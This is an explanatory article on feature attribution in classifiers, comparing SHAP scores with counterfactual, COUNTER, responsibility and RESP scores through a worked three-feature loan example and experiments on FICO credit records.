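# Feature Importance in Classifiers: Definitions by Intervention and Axioms for Attribution Scores

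## Classifiers, features and explanation scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank may use one to approve or deny loan applications, and a hospital may use one to sort scans into healthy and diseased. Each input is a list of features, which are single variables such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. An instance is one such list with its values filled in. Many classifiers now in use have so many internal parameters that nobody can tell from them why the bank denied a particular loan. Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining such decisions by giving each feature an attribution score, which should express how much the feature mattered to the decision.

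*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes a model and an instance and returns one real number per feature. A rule that gives every feature of every model a score of 7 meets this definition, so the definition alone doesn't make the scores meaningful. Researchers have tried to give them meaning in two ways. One is intervention, which means changing a feature's value in the input, leaving the other values alone, and seeing whether the classification changes. The other is a list of axioms, which are general properties that any acceptable score should have. The two approaches can disagree about which features matter.

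### A loan classifier with three features

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a bank that denies a customer's loan and has to say why. It treats the classifier as a black box, a program that one can run on any input but not look inside. Definitions are easier to compare on a much smaller loan classifier whose rule is known. Its three features are binary, 1 for present and 0 for absent: steady income, savings, and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot). It approves a loan if and only if the applicant has steady income AND (savings OR a guarantor).

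| Steady income | Savings | Guarantor | Output | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approved) | P |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (approved) | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (approved) | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (denied) | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (denied) | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (denied) | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (denied) | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (denied) | Q |

Applicant P has all three features and gets the loan, while applicant Q has none and does not get it. Suppose the eight combinations are equally common, so each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Then 3/8 of applicants get a loan.

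### The Shapley value and the SHAP score

One widely used family of scores comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, starts from a function v that gives the amount each coalition S of players can be sure of winning by itself. The players line up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player's value is the expected amount that player adds to the winnings of those already in line.

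Shapley illustrates this with a market in gloves. One player owns a left glove, and two others each own a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove sells for nothing. The owner of a right glove adds the dollar only when they arrive after the owner of the left glove and before the other owner of a right glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. So each right glove is worth 1/6 of a dollar to its owner, and the left glove is worth 2/3 of a dollar.

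For n players, with N the set of all of them, the value of player i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The term in brackets is what i then adds.

To apply the formula to a classifier, one puts features in the place of players and decides what a set of features is worth. The rule that fixes this worth is the value function. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the worth of a set S to be the model's expected output when the features in S have the values found in the instance and the rest remain unknown:

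$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]$$

They named the resulting Shapley value SHAP. (When features are correlated there is more than one way to fill in the unknown ones; with independent features, as in the loan example, the two usual ways coincide.)

For applicant P the worths come straight from the table of eight rows. With nothing known, the expected output is 3/8. Knowing only that P has steady income lifts it to 3/4, since three of the four applicants with income get the loan. Knowing only about the savings, or only about the guarantor, gives 1/2, and knowing about both still gives 1/2, because everything then hangs on income. Income together with either of the others gives 1, as do all three. There are six orders in which the features can become known:

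| Order | Income adds | Savings adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, savings | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| savings, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| savings, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, savings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| guarantor, savings, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **11/24** | **2/24** | **2/24** |

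Each row adds up to 5/8, and so do the averages. This is P's output minus the expected output, 1 − 3/8. The score for savings is small partly because the guarantor can substitute for them, so savings add nothing when the guarantor becomes known before they do. For Q, the same calculation gives −5/24 for income and −2/24 for each of the others, which add up to 0 − 3/8. A negative score means that learning the feature's value lowered the expected output, on average over the orders.

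The loan rule has the same structure as the glove market, with income as the left glove and savings and the guarantor as the two right ones. Income scores 11/24, while the left glove scores 2/3, because the value functions differ. In the glove market an absent player contributes nothing, whereas in the SHAP calculation an unknown feature still has an even chance of being present. If we instead set every unknown feature to 0, which amounts to comparing P with Q rather than with the average applicant, the scores become 16/24, 4/24 and 4/24, which sum to 1. The classifier, applicant and formula are unchanged. This small example supports the judgement of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

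Listing every set is easy for three features, but the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that an algorithm can still find exact SHAP scores in polynomial time for some classifiers, including binary decision trees, if the features are independent. For rules that are an OR of ANDs, such as the loan rule (income AND savings, OR income AND guarantor), finding the scores is in general as hard as counting all the inputs the rule accepts. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm for these rules can even tell in every case which of two features has the higher score. Much practical software therefore estimates the scores from samples, which adds sampling error to any doubts about the definition.

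### One decision or the whole model

The scores for P are local because they concern one decision, while a global score concerns the model as a whole. Bertossi and colleagues relate this difference to who wants the explanation. The customer whose application failed wants to know about that application, while a developer or an auditor wants to know what the model does in general.

Many practitioners average local scores to get a global score for each feature. As *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes, they compute the SHAP scores for many data points, average the absolute values for each feature, and discard the features whose average is small. They use absolute values because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. In the loan example, the signed average over the eight applicants is zero for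 every feature, while the averages of the absolute values are 9/24 for income and 3/24 each for savings and the guarantor.

An average of this kind can differ greatly from any individual score. P's savings get a score of 2/24. The same savings get 7/24 for an applicant with income and savings but no guarantor, because nothing else could have replaced them.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines a global score directly. It keeps Shapley's formula but values a set of features by its predictive power, meaning how much the model's average error across the dataset falls when the model has those features instead of none. If the measure is squared error and the target is the bank's own decisions, a set's value is the amount of variation in the decisions that the set accounts for. Income then gets 31/45 of the total,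 about 69 percent, and each of the other features gets 7/45, about 16 percent. The averaged local scores split 60, 20 and 20 percent. Both methods rank the features in the same order, but income's score is three times that of savings under local averaging and more than four times under the global method.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, think the global version is better justified. Variation explained cannot be negative and cannot shrink when a feature is added, so a higher value means more predictive power. The local value function cannot be read this way. As Q's features become known, the expected output drops from 3/8 to 0, even though those features determine the decision. Amoukou and Brunel ask what a local SHAP score measures about a feature's contribution to a single prediction, and they find no clear answer in the value function itself.

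A feature's global average score can also be zero even when the function depends on that feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, with data lying on a ring in the plane. The function's output visibly varies with the first feature, although that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring. The calculation mixes values from different data points, so it evaluates the function on combinations off the ring, where a designer can choose outputs that cancel the effect. The researchers propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the scores also cover combinations missing from the original data. If a feature's exact score is then zero on all the combinations covered, the function does not use that feature on them. The loan example does not have this problem because all eight combinations occur.

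### What axioms are for

P's income now has two scores, 11/24 and 16/24. We cannot check them against the true importance of P's income because nobody has a measurement of it. The eight rows fully describe the loan classifier, but they do not determine which score is right.

A common experimental test of attribution methods for images alters the pixels with the highest scores and records how far the model's confidence falls. A good method should pick pixels whose alteration lowers confidence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and confidence may fall for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the score falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may legitimately use the background. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for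 example, some of the score fell on the leaf. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not think of a test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

Axioms narrow the choice of scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features, but only one prediction to constrain them. If we require only that P's scores sum to 5/8, infinitely many triples qualify, including one that gives the whole amount to income. If we also require that features with interchangeable roles get equal scores, savings and the guarantor must match, which leaves a single number free. Further axioms about how scores for different games relate to each other fix that number. Shapley's original result, which Sobolev sets out in the *Encyclopedia of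 Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, is that exactly one formula satisfies three axioms.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the results of this kind of argument do not depend on the dataset used to test a method, because a claim such as "these scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output" is a theorem about the method. They also report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which explanation is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers, and it helps to have those axioms written down.

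But the uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen the value function. Both sets of scores for P come from Shapley's formula and satisfy his axioms, each for its own game, and the axioms don't determine which game to use. Wang and colleagues also warn that the usual axioms may be necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau worry instead that the usual axioms are too strong, and they keep only one of those they examine.

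Some recent work builds test cases with a known answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial data so that a feature can be removed without producing an unnatural input, which is hard to do with real data. It takes each feature's contribution to the model's own prediction as the truth. Benchmarks like this can expose a method that credits the wrong features, but they still depend on a choice of comparison. The reference scores in *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small test models, are relative to a baseline input, and P's two scores for income show how much the choice of baseline can change a score.

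Amoukou and Brunel conclude that variable importance has no ground truth because it has several definitions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the same point by asking what it would mean for a feature not to matter. The feature might carry no information about the outcome, or none beyond what the other features carry. Leaving it out might not reduce accuracy. The model's output might never depend on it, or changing it in the world might have no effect. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses and relevant in another, so a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing which sense its designer intended.

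Two questions remain about any attribution score. The first is what makes a feature important to a classification. The second is whether readers can identify the important features from a score with good formal properties.

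## Changing one feature while the others stay fixed

To find out whether P's savings mattered to the loan, one can run the classifier again with the savings taken away and compare the two outputs. The single-change test turns this into a definition. Let f(x) be the output for instance x, and let x[i := b] be the same instance with feature i set to b. Feature i matters for x if

$$f(x[i:=b])\neq f(x)\quad\text{for some possible value } b \text{ of feature } i.$$

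P has steady income, savings and a guarantor. P would not get the loan without the income, so income passes the test. If P lost only the savings or only the guarantor, the other would be enough, so neither of those passes. Q has none of the three, and no single one of them is enough for a loan, so none passes.

The main argument for the test is that people can check its verdicts. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick assume only black-box access to the system. With that access, one can check all three verdicts for P by running the loan classifier four times. A few runs on P's application could not confirm the SHAP score of 2/24 for P's savings, because that score also averages over other applicants.

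This kind of check can overturn a reasonable-looking explanation. Bertossi and colleagues trained a classifier on credit records from the scoring company FICO and examined one applicant whom it rated a high risk. An explanation method that reads the model's internal weights gave two features about late payments as the top reasons. No change to either feature alters the rating, but raising a third feature, the external risk estimate, from 61 to 81 does. The weights for the late-payment features stay between 1.5 and 1.9 whatever the features' values, whereas raising the external risk estimate from 61 to 81 reduces its weight from about 3 to 0. The weights at the applicant's current values do not show this difference.

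### One instance or any instance

The test applies to one instance at a time. Passing for at least one instance is a weaker condition, equivalent to the feature not being a dummy. A dummy feature is one whose value never affects the output, whatever the other features are. If feature i passes at x with the value b, then x and x[i := b] differ only in feature i and have different outputs, so i is not a dummy.

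A feature that affects the output for some inputs can still fail the test at a given instance. For example, P's savings fail the test for P, but they decide the outcome for an applicant with steady income and no guarantor.

| Income, savings, guarantor | Output | Features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (P) | approved | income |
| 1, 1, 0 | approved | income, savings |
| 1, 0, 1 | approved | income, guarantor |
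| 1, 0, 0 | denied | savings, guarantor |
| 0, 1, 1 | denied | income |
| 0, 1, 0 | denied | income |
| 0, 0, 1 | denied | income |
| 0, 0, 0 (Q) | denied | none |

Mathematicians who study functions of binary inputs have long used the same idea. In *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011), an input is "pivotal" if flipping it changes the output, and its influence is the probability that it is pivotal when all the inputs are random. Income is pivotal in six of the eight rows, so its influence is 3/4. Savings and the guarantor each have influence 1/4. These numbers describe the whole classifier and are a poor guide to P's case, where savings have no effect.

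Only one row of the table has no passing feature, but in real data this can be the usual result. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, replacing any single feature had no effect on the prediction. Bertossi and his co-authors, working with credit data, found that a typical feature did have some effect, so how often the result is empty evidently depends on the model and the data. Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, counts empty results as a problem for any score based on single changes, because they leave the customer without an explanation. The empty result for Q is still accurate, because no single improvement would have got Q the loan. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that none of Q's features mattered.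 One remedy is to change some other features first (a contingency set) and then apply the test.

### From a verdict to a degree

The test counts every alternative value equally, however unusual it is. Bertossi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer called Alice, whose bank has denied her a loan. A clerk searches millions of records and finds one customer who got the loan and had exactly Alice's features, except that he was born in Luxembourg, so Alice's birthplace passes the test. But "because you were not born in Luxembourg" is a poor explanation, since the bank also turned down almost everyone else who matched Alice in all but birthplace.

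Their COUNTER score takes this into account by replacing "some value" with a random one. It is the outcome minus its expected value when only feature i is drawn again from the population:

$$\text{COUNTER}_i(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}\,]$$

Here x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i. If we code the outcome we want to explain as 1, the score is the probability that the new value changes the outcome. For P, a redrawn income is present half the time, so income scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Savings and the guarantor each score 1 − 1 = 0. All three features score 0 for Q. If one customer in 10,000 was born in Luxembourg, and no other birthplace would have helped, Alice's birthplace scores 0.0001.

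*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) gives an abstract version of the same difficulty, in which a feature has k possible values and exactly one of them changes the label. The yes/no result is the same whether k is 2 or 2,000, but COUNTER is 1/k if the values are equally likely. Two features that pass the test can therefore differ in strength, as *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also points out, because changing one may switch the label less often than changing the other.

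Datta and his co-authors had defined essentially the same quantity earlier, as the probability that a feature is pivotal when its value is redrawn. They also allow a fixed replacement value, which suits a different kind of question, such as why P got the loan when Q did not. To answer it, one can replace P's feature values with Q's, one at a time. Only the change in income alters the decision.

Redrawing differs slightly from flipping because the new value may equal the old one, so P's income scores only 1/2 even though P would certainly lose the loan without it. *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, a mathematical paper on binary functions, uses redrawing rather than flipping because redrawing still makes sense when an input has more than two values. Over the eight applicants, the probability that a redraw changes the decision is 3/8 for income and 1/8 for each of the other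 features, half the influences above.

These values are also the averages of the absolute SHAP scores. The two match whenever the features are independent, each is present in half the people, and gaining a feature never turns an approval into a rejection, as in the loan rule. They differ for a rule that accepts people with exactly one of two features. Under that rule, redrawing either feature changes the decision half the time, while the average absolute SHAP score is 1/4.

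There is a version of the redraw for a model's accuracy as well. Permutation importance, which *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes, shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's average error rises:

$$FI_j=\mathbb{E}\,[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))]-\mathbb{E}\,[L(Y,f(X))]$$

Y is the true answer, L measures the error, and the tilde marks the shuffled feature. If the true answers are the bank's own decisions, the loan classifier makes no errors before the shuffling, so each feature's importance is the share of decisions that shuffling it changes, again 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. With real outcomes, a feature that changes many predictions without making them more accurate has a high chance of being pivotal but a permutation importance near zero.

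All these averages depend on the population. Suppose nine applicants in ten had steady income. P's income would then score 1/10 instead of 1/2, although neither the classifier nor P has changed. An applicant who has savings and a guarantor but no income would get 9/10 for the missing income. This may be useful in an explanation, because people tend to find unusual facts more informative than usual ones. It is less useful to an auditor checking whether birthplace can affect a loan at all. The clerk's discovery about Luxembourg is important evidence for the auditor, who would probably miss it because a score of 0.0001 would put it at the bottom of a long list.

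### COUNTER as one term of the SHAP score

COUNTER is closely related to the SHAP score. In the formula for the SHAP score of feature i, take the term in which S contains every other feature, so that i comes last. Its weight is (n − 1)! · 0!/n!, which is 1/n. With all the features known, the expected output is just f(x). The term is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]=\frac{1}{n}\bigl[f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}]\bigr]=\frac{\text{COUNTER}_i(x)}{n}$$

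as Bertossi and colleagues proved. For P's income it is 1/2 divided by 3, or 1/6. The table of six orders in the previous section gives the same result: income comes last in two of them and adds 1/2 each time, and two halves divided by six is 1/6.

The remaining 7/24 of income's score comes from orders in which savings or the guarantor is still unknown when income becomes known. For savings, the last-position term is zero, so the whole score of 2/24 comes from earlier positions. This score reflects how much savings help applicants who may lack a guarantor, even though P has one.

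Whether this counts against SHAP depends on what one wants to know. P's outcome would have been the same without the savings, and only the last position tests this. That position has a weight of 1/n, or one thirtieth of the total in a model with 30 features. But the earlier positions show that savings could have replaced the guarantor, which the single-change test misses. They also give Q's features non-zero scores where COUNTER gives only zeros. Bertossi and his co-authors conclude that the two kinds of score are somewhat correlated but rest on different principles.

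### Which values and which features count

The definition relies on a feature's "possible values" without specifying what they are. Suppose the bank adds a rule that refuses any applicant whose current account holds more than $50 million, because it assumes such a figure is a typing error. Setting P's balance to $60 million changes the decision, so the balance passes the test for P, just as income does, and for every other approved applicant. If one applicant in a million has such a balance, COUNTER gives the balance a score of 0.000001. Nobody explaining the loan to P would mention the balance, but an engineer looking for inputs that make the program behave unexpectedly would want to know about it, so the yes/no test is more useful to the engineer than the score.

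The same case shows why the test can be hard to check in practice. A tester who tries balances up to $10 million will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that there is none. A single value that changes the outcome proves that a feature passes, but proving that it fails requires covering every value. This is easy for features with few values. Computing COUNTER takes at most one run of the classifier per value, so 30 features with ten values each need at most 300 runs. No finite number of runs can prove that a continuous feature of a black-box model fails.

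Splitting a continuous feature into ranges makes its list of possible values finite, but it also makes it unclear what counts as one feature. The FICO classifier turns 23 features into 165 yes/no inputs, one for each range of each feature. Switching on a new range for the applicant's risk estimate without switching off the current one would place the estimate in two ranges at once. As Bertossi notes, an admissible change must keep exactly one range per feature switched on, so two inputs have to change together and be treated as one feature.

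Grouping features can also change the result of the single-change test. If the bank's form combined savings and guarantor into a single item called "security", with the values none, savings, guarantor and both, P would lose the loan when security changed from "both" to "none". Security would therefore pass the test, although neither savings nor guarantor passes separately. The bank's decisions are the same under either form, so the result depends on how the features are listed. To find out whether savings and the guarantor matter jointly, a tester has to change both at once.

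People can also disagree about whether something counts as a value. The FICO records use the number −9 for missing information. Suppose an applicant may leave the guarantor field on the loan form blank, and the program denies every incomplete application. P's guarantor then passes the test if "blank" is a possible value and fails if the only values are "yes" and "no". Both sides agree about what the classifier does, so running it more will not settle whether leaving the field blank is a way of not having a guarantor or a separate matter of filling in forms. Once they agree on a list of values, anyone can check the verdict. With COUNTER they would also have to agree on how common blank forms are.

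Some values are possible on their own but not in combination with the values that stay fixed. Bertossi's example is a region where it never rains in a strong wind. He proposes writing down such constraints and rejecting any changed instance that breaks them. Using only real cases, as the clerk did when he compared Alice with an actual customer, also avoids impossible combinations, but records that differ in only one feature can be very rare. For 10,000 records with 30 features of ten values each, a bound by Bertossi and colleagues implies a chance of at most about 3 in 10²⁴ that a random instance has a record differing from it in at most one feature. The bound assumes that every combination of values is equally likely. Real customers are more alike, so matches will be more common, but a bank cannot count on finding one for each customer. The researchers therefore ran the classifier on invented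 customers, drawing each new value from that feature's overall distribution. This ignores correlations between features, so some of the invented customers may be impossible.

### Changing an input and changing the world

When a tester removes P's savings, only an entry in the classifier's input changes, and P still has the money. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the inputs that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but an intervention on the input makes them differ.

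Changing a classifier's inputs requires almost no knowledge about causes in the world. Janzing and his co-authors point out that the tester needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, which is certain because the program computes the output from them. The tester can also hold the other inputs exactly fixed, which is rarely possible with people. Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on two datasets, with and without gender among the inputs, and measured how gender related to the output. When they withheld gender from one classifier predicting arrests, the correlation fell only from 0.265 to 0.253, but the average probability that gender was pivotal fell from 0.135 to exactly 0, as it did for every classifier that did not receive gender. The intervention could therefore show whether the classifier used gender, which the correlation could not.

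The test's result, however, describes only the program. Suppose P actually spends the savings, and the guarantor, alarmed by this, withdraws. P now has only income, and the bank denies the loan. P's savings fail the single-change test, even though spending them would lead to a denial, because the test holds the guarantor fixed while the real guarantor reacts to the spending. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, similarly warns that a feature's importance for a model does not imply that the feature has a causal effect on the real outcome. Determining which changes a person can actually make requires knowledge that the classifier does not contain.

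The gap matters most for discrimination. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses job experience and zip code but not ethnicity, so changing ethnicity in the data doesn't change the output. But where people live is associated with their ethnicity, so information about ethnicity still reaches the model through the zip code. The single-change test correctly shows whether the model uses ethnicity as an input, but an auditor who wants to know whether applicants of different ethnicities get different decisions has to compare decisions across the groups. If the decisions differ, changing the inputs can help identify which one accounts for the difference. Datta and his co-authors do this by randomising one input at a time and measuring how much of the difference between the groups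 disappears.

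## Outcomes that no single change can alter

P's savings and guarantor both fail the single-change test, although P would not get the loan without at least one of them. Q's features all fail it too, but Q would get the loan with steady income and either savings or a guarantor. In both cases, changing a feature affects the outcome only if another feature has also changed.

The same problem arises in law with the "but-for" test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a forest fire that breaks out when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither passes the but-for test. Similarly, as long as P has income, either savings or the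 guarantor is enough to get the loan, so neither passes the test.

### Causes that need a contingency

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event rather than what causes events of that kind in general. They apply the but-for test after changing some of the other facts. P would still get the loan without the guarantor, but removing the savings as well would lead to a refusal. P's savings are therefore a cause of the approval, and the guarantor makes up the contingency set, the features that have to change first.

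When a classifier's features do not influence one another, the original version of the theory comes down to two conditions. Let Γ be a set of features that does not contain feature i, and let x′ be the instance after the features in Γ have taken new values. Feature i is a cause of the outcome at x if, for some choice of Γ and of the new values,

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x'[i:=b])\neq f(x)\ \text{ for some value } b.$$

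The first condition keeps the contingency from altering the outcome by itself. For example, taking away P's income is not a permissible contingency for the savings, because that change alone would make P lose the loan. If Γ is empty, the conditions reduce to the single-change test.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this into a number. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

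$$\frac{1}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

where Γ is its smallest contingency set, and anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes was decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

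| Feature | P (approved): change first | Responsibility | Q (denied): change first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | nothing | 1 | savings or guarantor | 1/2 |
| Savings | guarantor | 1/2 | income | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | savings | 1/2 | income | 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a component with responsibility 1 can bring the whole system down alone. In these terms, P's income is a single point of failure, and the savings and the guarantor are backups for each other. Responsibility is also useful to a rejected applicant, because Bertossi shows that the feature values with the highest responsibility are exactly those that change in at least one of the alternative applications that get a different label with the fewest changes.

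Some evidence suggests that people judge in a similar way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments with a game in which members of a group counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility. "Responsibility" is still a technical term here. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, and Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) warn that judgements of causal responsibility do not automatically carry over to blame or legal liability.

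### The RESP score

Responsibility has the same weakness as the single-change test when features have many values, because one unusual value is enough to make a feature a cause. Bertossi and colleagues therefore combined it with COUNTER, their score for the effect of redrawing one feature at random. The result is the RESP score, which they compute for feature i as follows:

1. Start with an empty contingency set and redraw only feature i. If this can change the outcome, RESP equals COUNTER.
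2. If it cannot, change one other feature to a value that leaves the outcome as it was, and then redraw feature i.
3. If no contingency of that size works, try two other features, then three, and stop at the first size that gives a non-zero result.
4. Divide the result by one plus the number of features in the contingency set. If several contingencies of that size work, take the highest score.

With the outcome to be explained coded as 1, each contingency gives the score

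$$\frac{f(x')-\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_{-i}=x'_{-i}\,]}{1+|\Gamma|}$$

and RESP is the maximum of this over the contingencies of the smallest size that works.

If each loan feature is again present half the time, P's income keeps its COUNTER score of 1/2. Redrawing P's savings has no effect unless the guarantor is removed first. P then loses the loan half the time, and dividing by two gives savings a score of 1/4. The guarantor also scores 1/4. For Q, redrawing any feature has an effect only after one other change, so all three score 1/4. P's scores add up to 1 and Q's to 3/4, because the definition doesn't fix the total.

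Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*, illustrates the averaging with an 18-year-old plumber who earns $70,000, lives in Harlem and cannot get a loan. He would get the loan if he were 25, or if he earned $80,000 and lived in Brooklyn, though neither of those last two changes is enough alone. Counting the changes needed gives his age a responsibility of 1 and his income 1/2. But if 25 is the only age that works, out of 50 equally common ages, age gets a RESP score of only 1/50. If half of all incomes would get him the loan once he lived in Brooklyn, income gets 1/4 and now ranks above age.

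### Which population to draw from

The redrawn values can come only from real records, or separately for each feature from that feature's overall distribution. Bertossi and co-authors proved that using only real records almost never works for RESP, even when contingency sets are large.

The argument runs as follows. To get a non-zero score from real records alone, one needs a record that differs from the applicant only in the contingency set, and a second record that differs from the first only in feature i and has the other label. If the contingency set has at most c features, the second record differs from the applicant in at most c + 1. For N records, where feature j has |Dⱼ| possible values, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant has such a record is at most

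$$\frac{N\,\bigl(1+\sum_j|D_j|\bigr)^{c+1}}{\prod_j|D_j|}$$

With 30 features of ten values each, 10,000 records and contingency sets of up to eight features, this bound is 10⁴ · 301⁹ / 10³⁰, or about 2 in 10,000. The paper gives 2 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the bound is very loose. If we directly count the combinations that differ from a given record in at most nine features, the chance is below 6 in 100 billion. An explanation that needs eight other changes first would be of little use to a customer anyway.

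SHAP has the opposite difficulty. Its early positions fix only a few features, so plenty of real records match, but drawing the features independently can make the exact scores infeasible to compute. Bertossi and colleagues proved this even for classifiers as simple as an AND of clauses that each contain at most two features joined by OR. Arenas and colleagues' result concerned ORs of ANDs. The loan rule, income AND (savings OR guarantor), has the form Bertossi and colleagues studied and illustrates their proof. P's SHAP scores add up to 5/8, so the expected output is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8, which means the rule approves three of the eight combinations. Computing SHAP scores for such a rule therefore also gives a way to count the combinations it approves. For large rules of this form, that counting problem is #P-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

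Responsibility is also hard to compute. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that it is intractable even when every feature is binary, because the smallest contingency set may be hard to find. A computer can quickly check all 43,500 ways of setting two out of 30 ten-valued features, but there are about 14 quadrillion ways of setting nine.

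### The experiment with credit records

These results shaped Bertossi and colleagues' experiment on the FICO credit records. They computed RESP with independently drawn features and SHAP with real records, and they limited contingency sets to one feature. The data contain 10,459 records with 23 features each. After removing 588 records with every value missing, they trained a classifier to predict whether a person would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Its AUC was 0.812, meaning that 81 percent of the time it gives a randomly chosen person who fell that far behind a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. It rated 1,020 people in the test data as high risk.

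RESP gave no explanation for 101 of the 1,020 people. No change to one or two features would have altered their ratings, as with an applicant who needs three improvements at once. Each of the other 919 had at least one feature with a non-zero score.

The researchers compared RESP and SHAP with an explanation designed for this particular model. The classifier sorts the features into ten groups, computes a risk for each and combines the results. The model-specific explanation picks the two groups that add most to the person's risk, then up to two features from each. Both this explanation and RESP ranked the number of months since the person's latest credit inquiry first more often than any other feature. SHAP never ranked it first.

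The external risk estimate was the second most common top feature under RESP, but it never came first in the model-specific explanation. The applicant whose rating changes when this estimate rises from 61 to 81 shows why. The estimate had the highest score of any single feature, but its group added only 1.29 to the total, compared with 1.74 for the late-payment group, so the two late-payment features came first.

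| Pair of explanations | People with at least one shared feature in the top four | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific and RESP | 86.8% | 0.276 |
| Model-specific and SHAP | 88.5% | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | not stated | 0.263 |

Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of four that share two features score 0.33. RESP's average overlap with the model-specific explanation is 0.276, only a little above SHAP's, although Bertossi and colleagues describe RESP as very close to that explanation. Part of the disagreement comes from the 101 people who have no RESP explanation. Without them, RESP would share a feature with the model-specific list for about 96 percent of the remaining people.

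It is hard to tell what the comparison shows about the definitions, because RESP and SHAP were computed on different populations. The researchers attribute SHAP's low ranking of the latest inquiry to the population. High and low risk were about equally common at each value of this feature, so learning it first adds almost nothing. Learning it late adds nothing either, because so few real records still match the person by then. The researchers conjecture that a better model of the population would remove the effect. The model-specific explanation is also a doubtful standard. The researchers count agreement with it in favour of RESP, but when it disagrees with RESP about the external risk estimate, they conclude that the model-specific explanation is wrong. That conclusion has better support, since anyone can check it by running the classifier with an estimate of 81.

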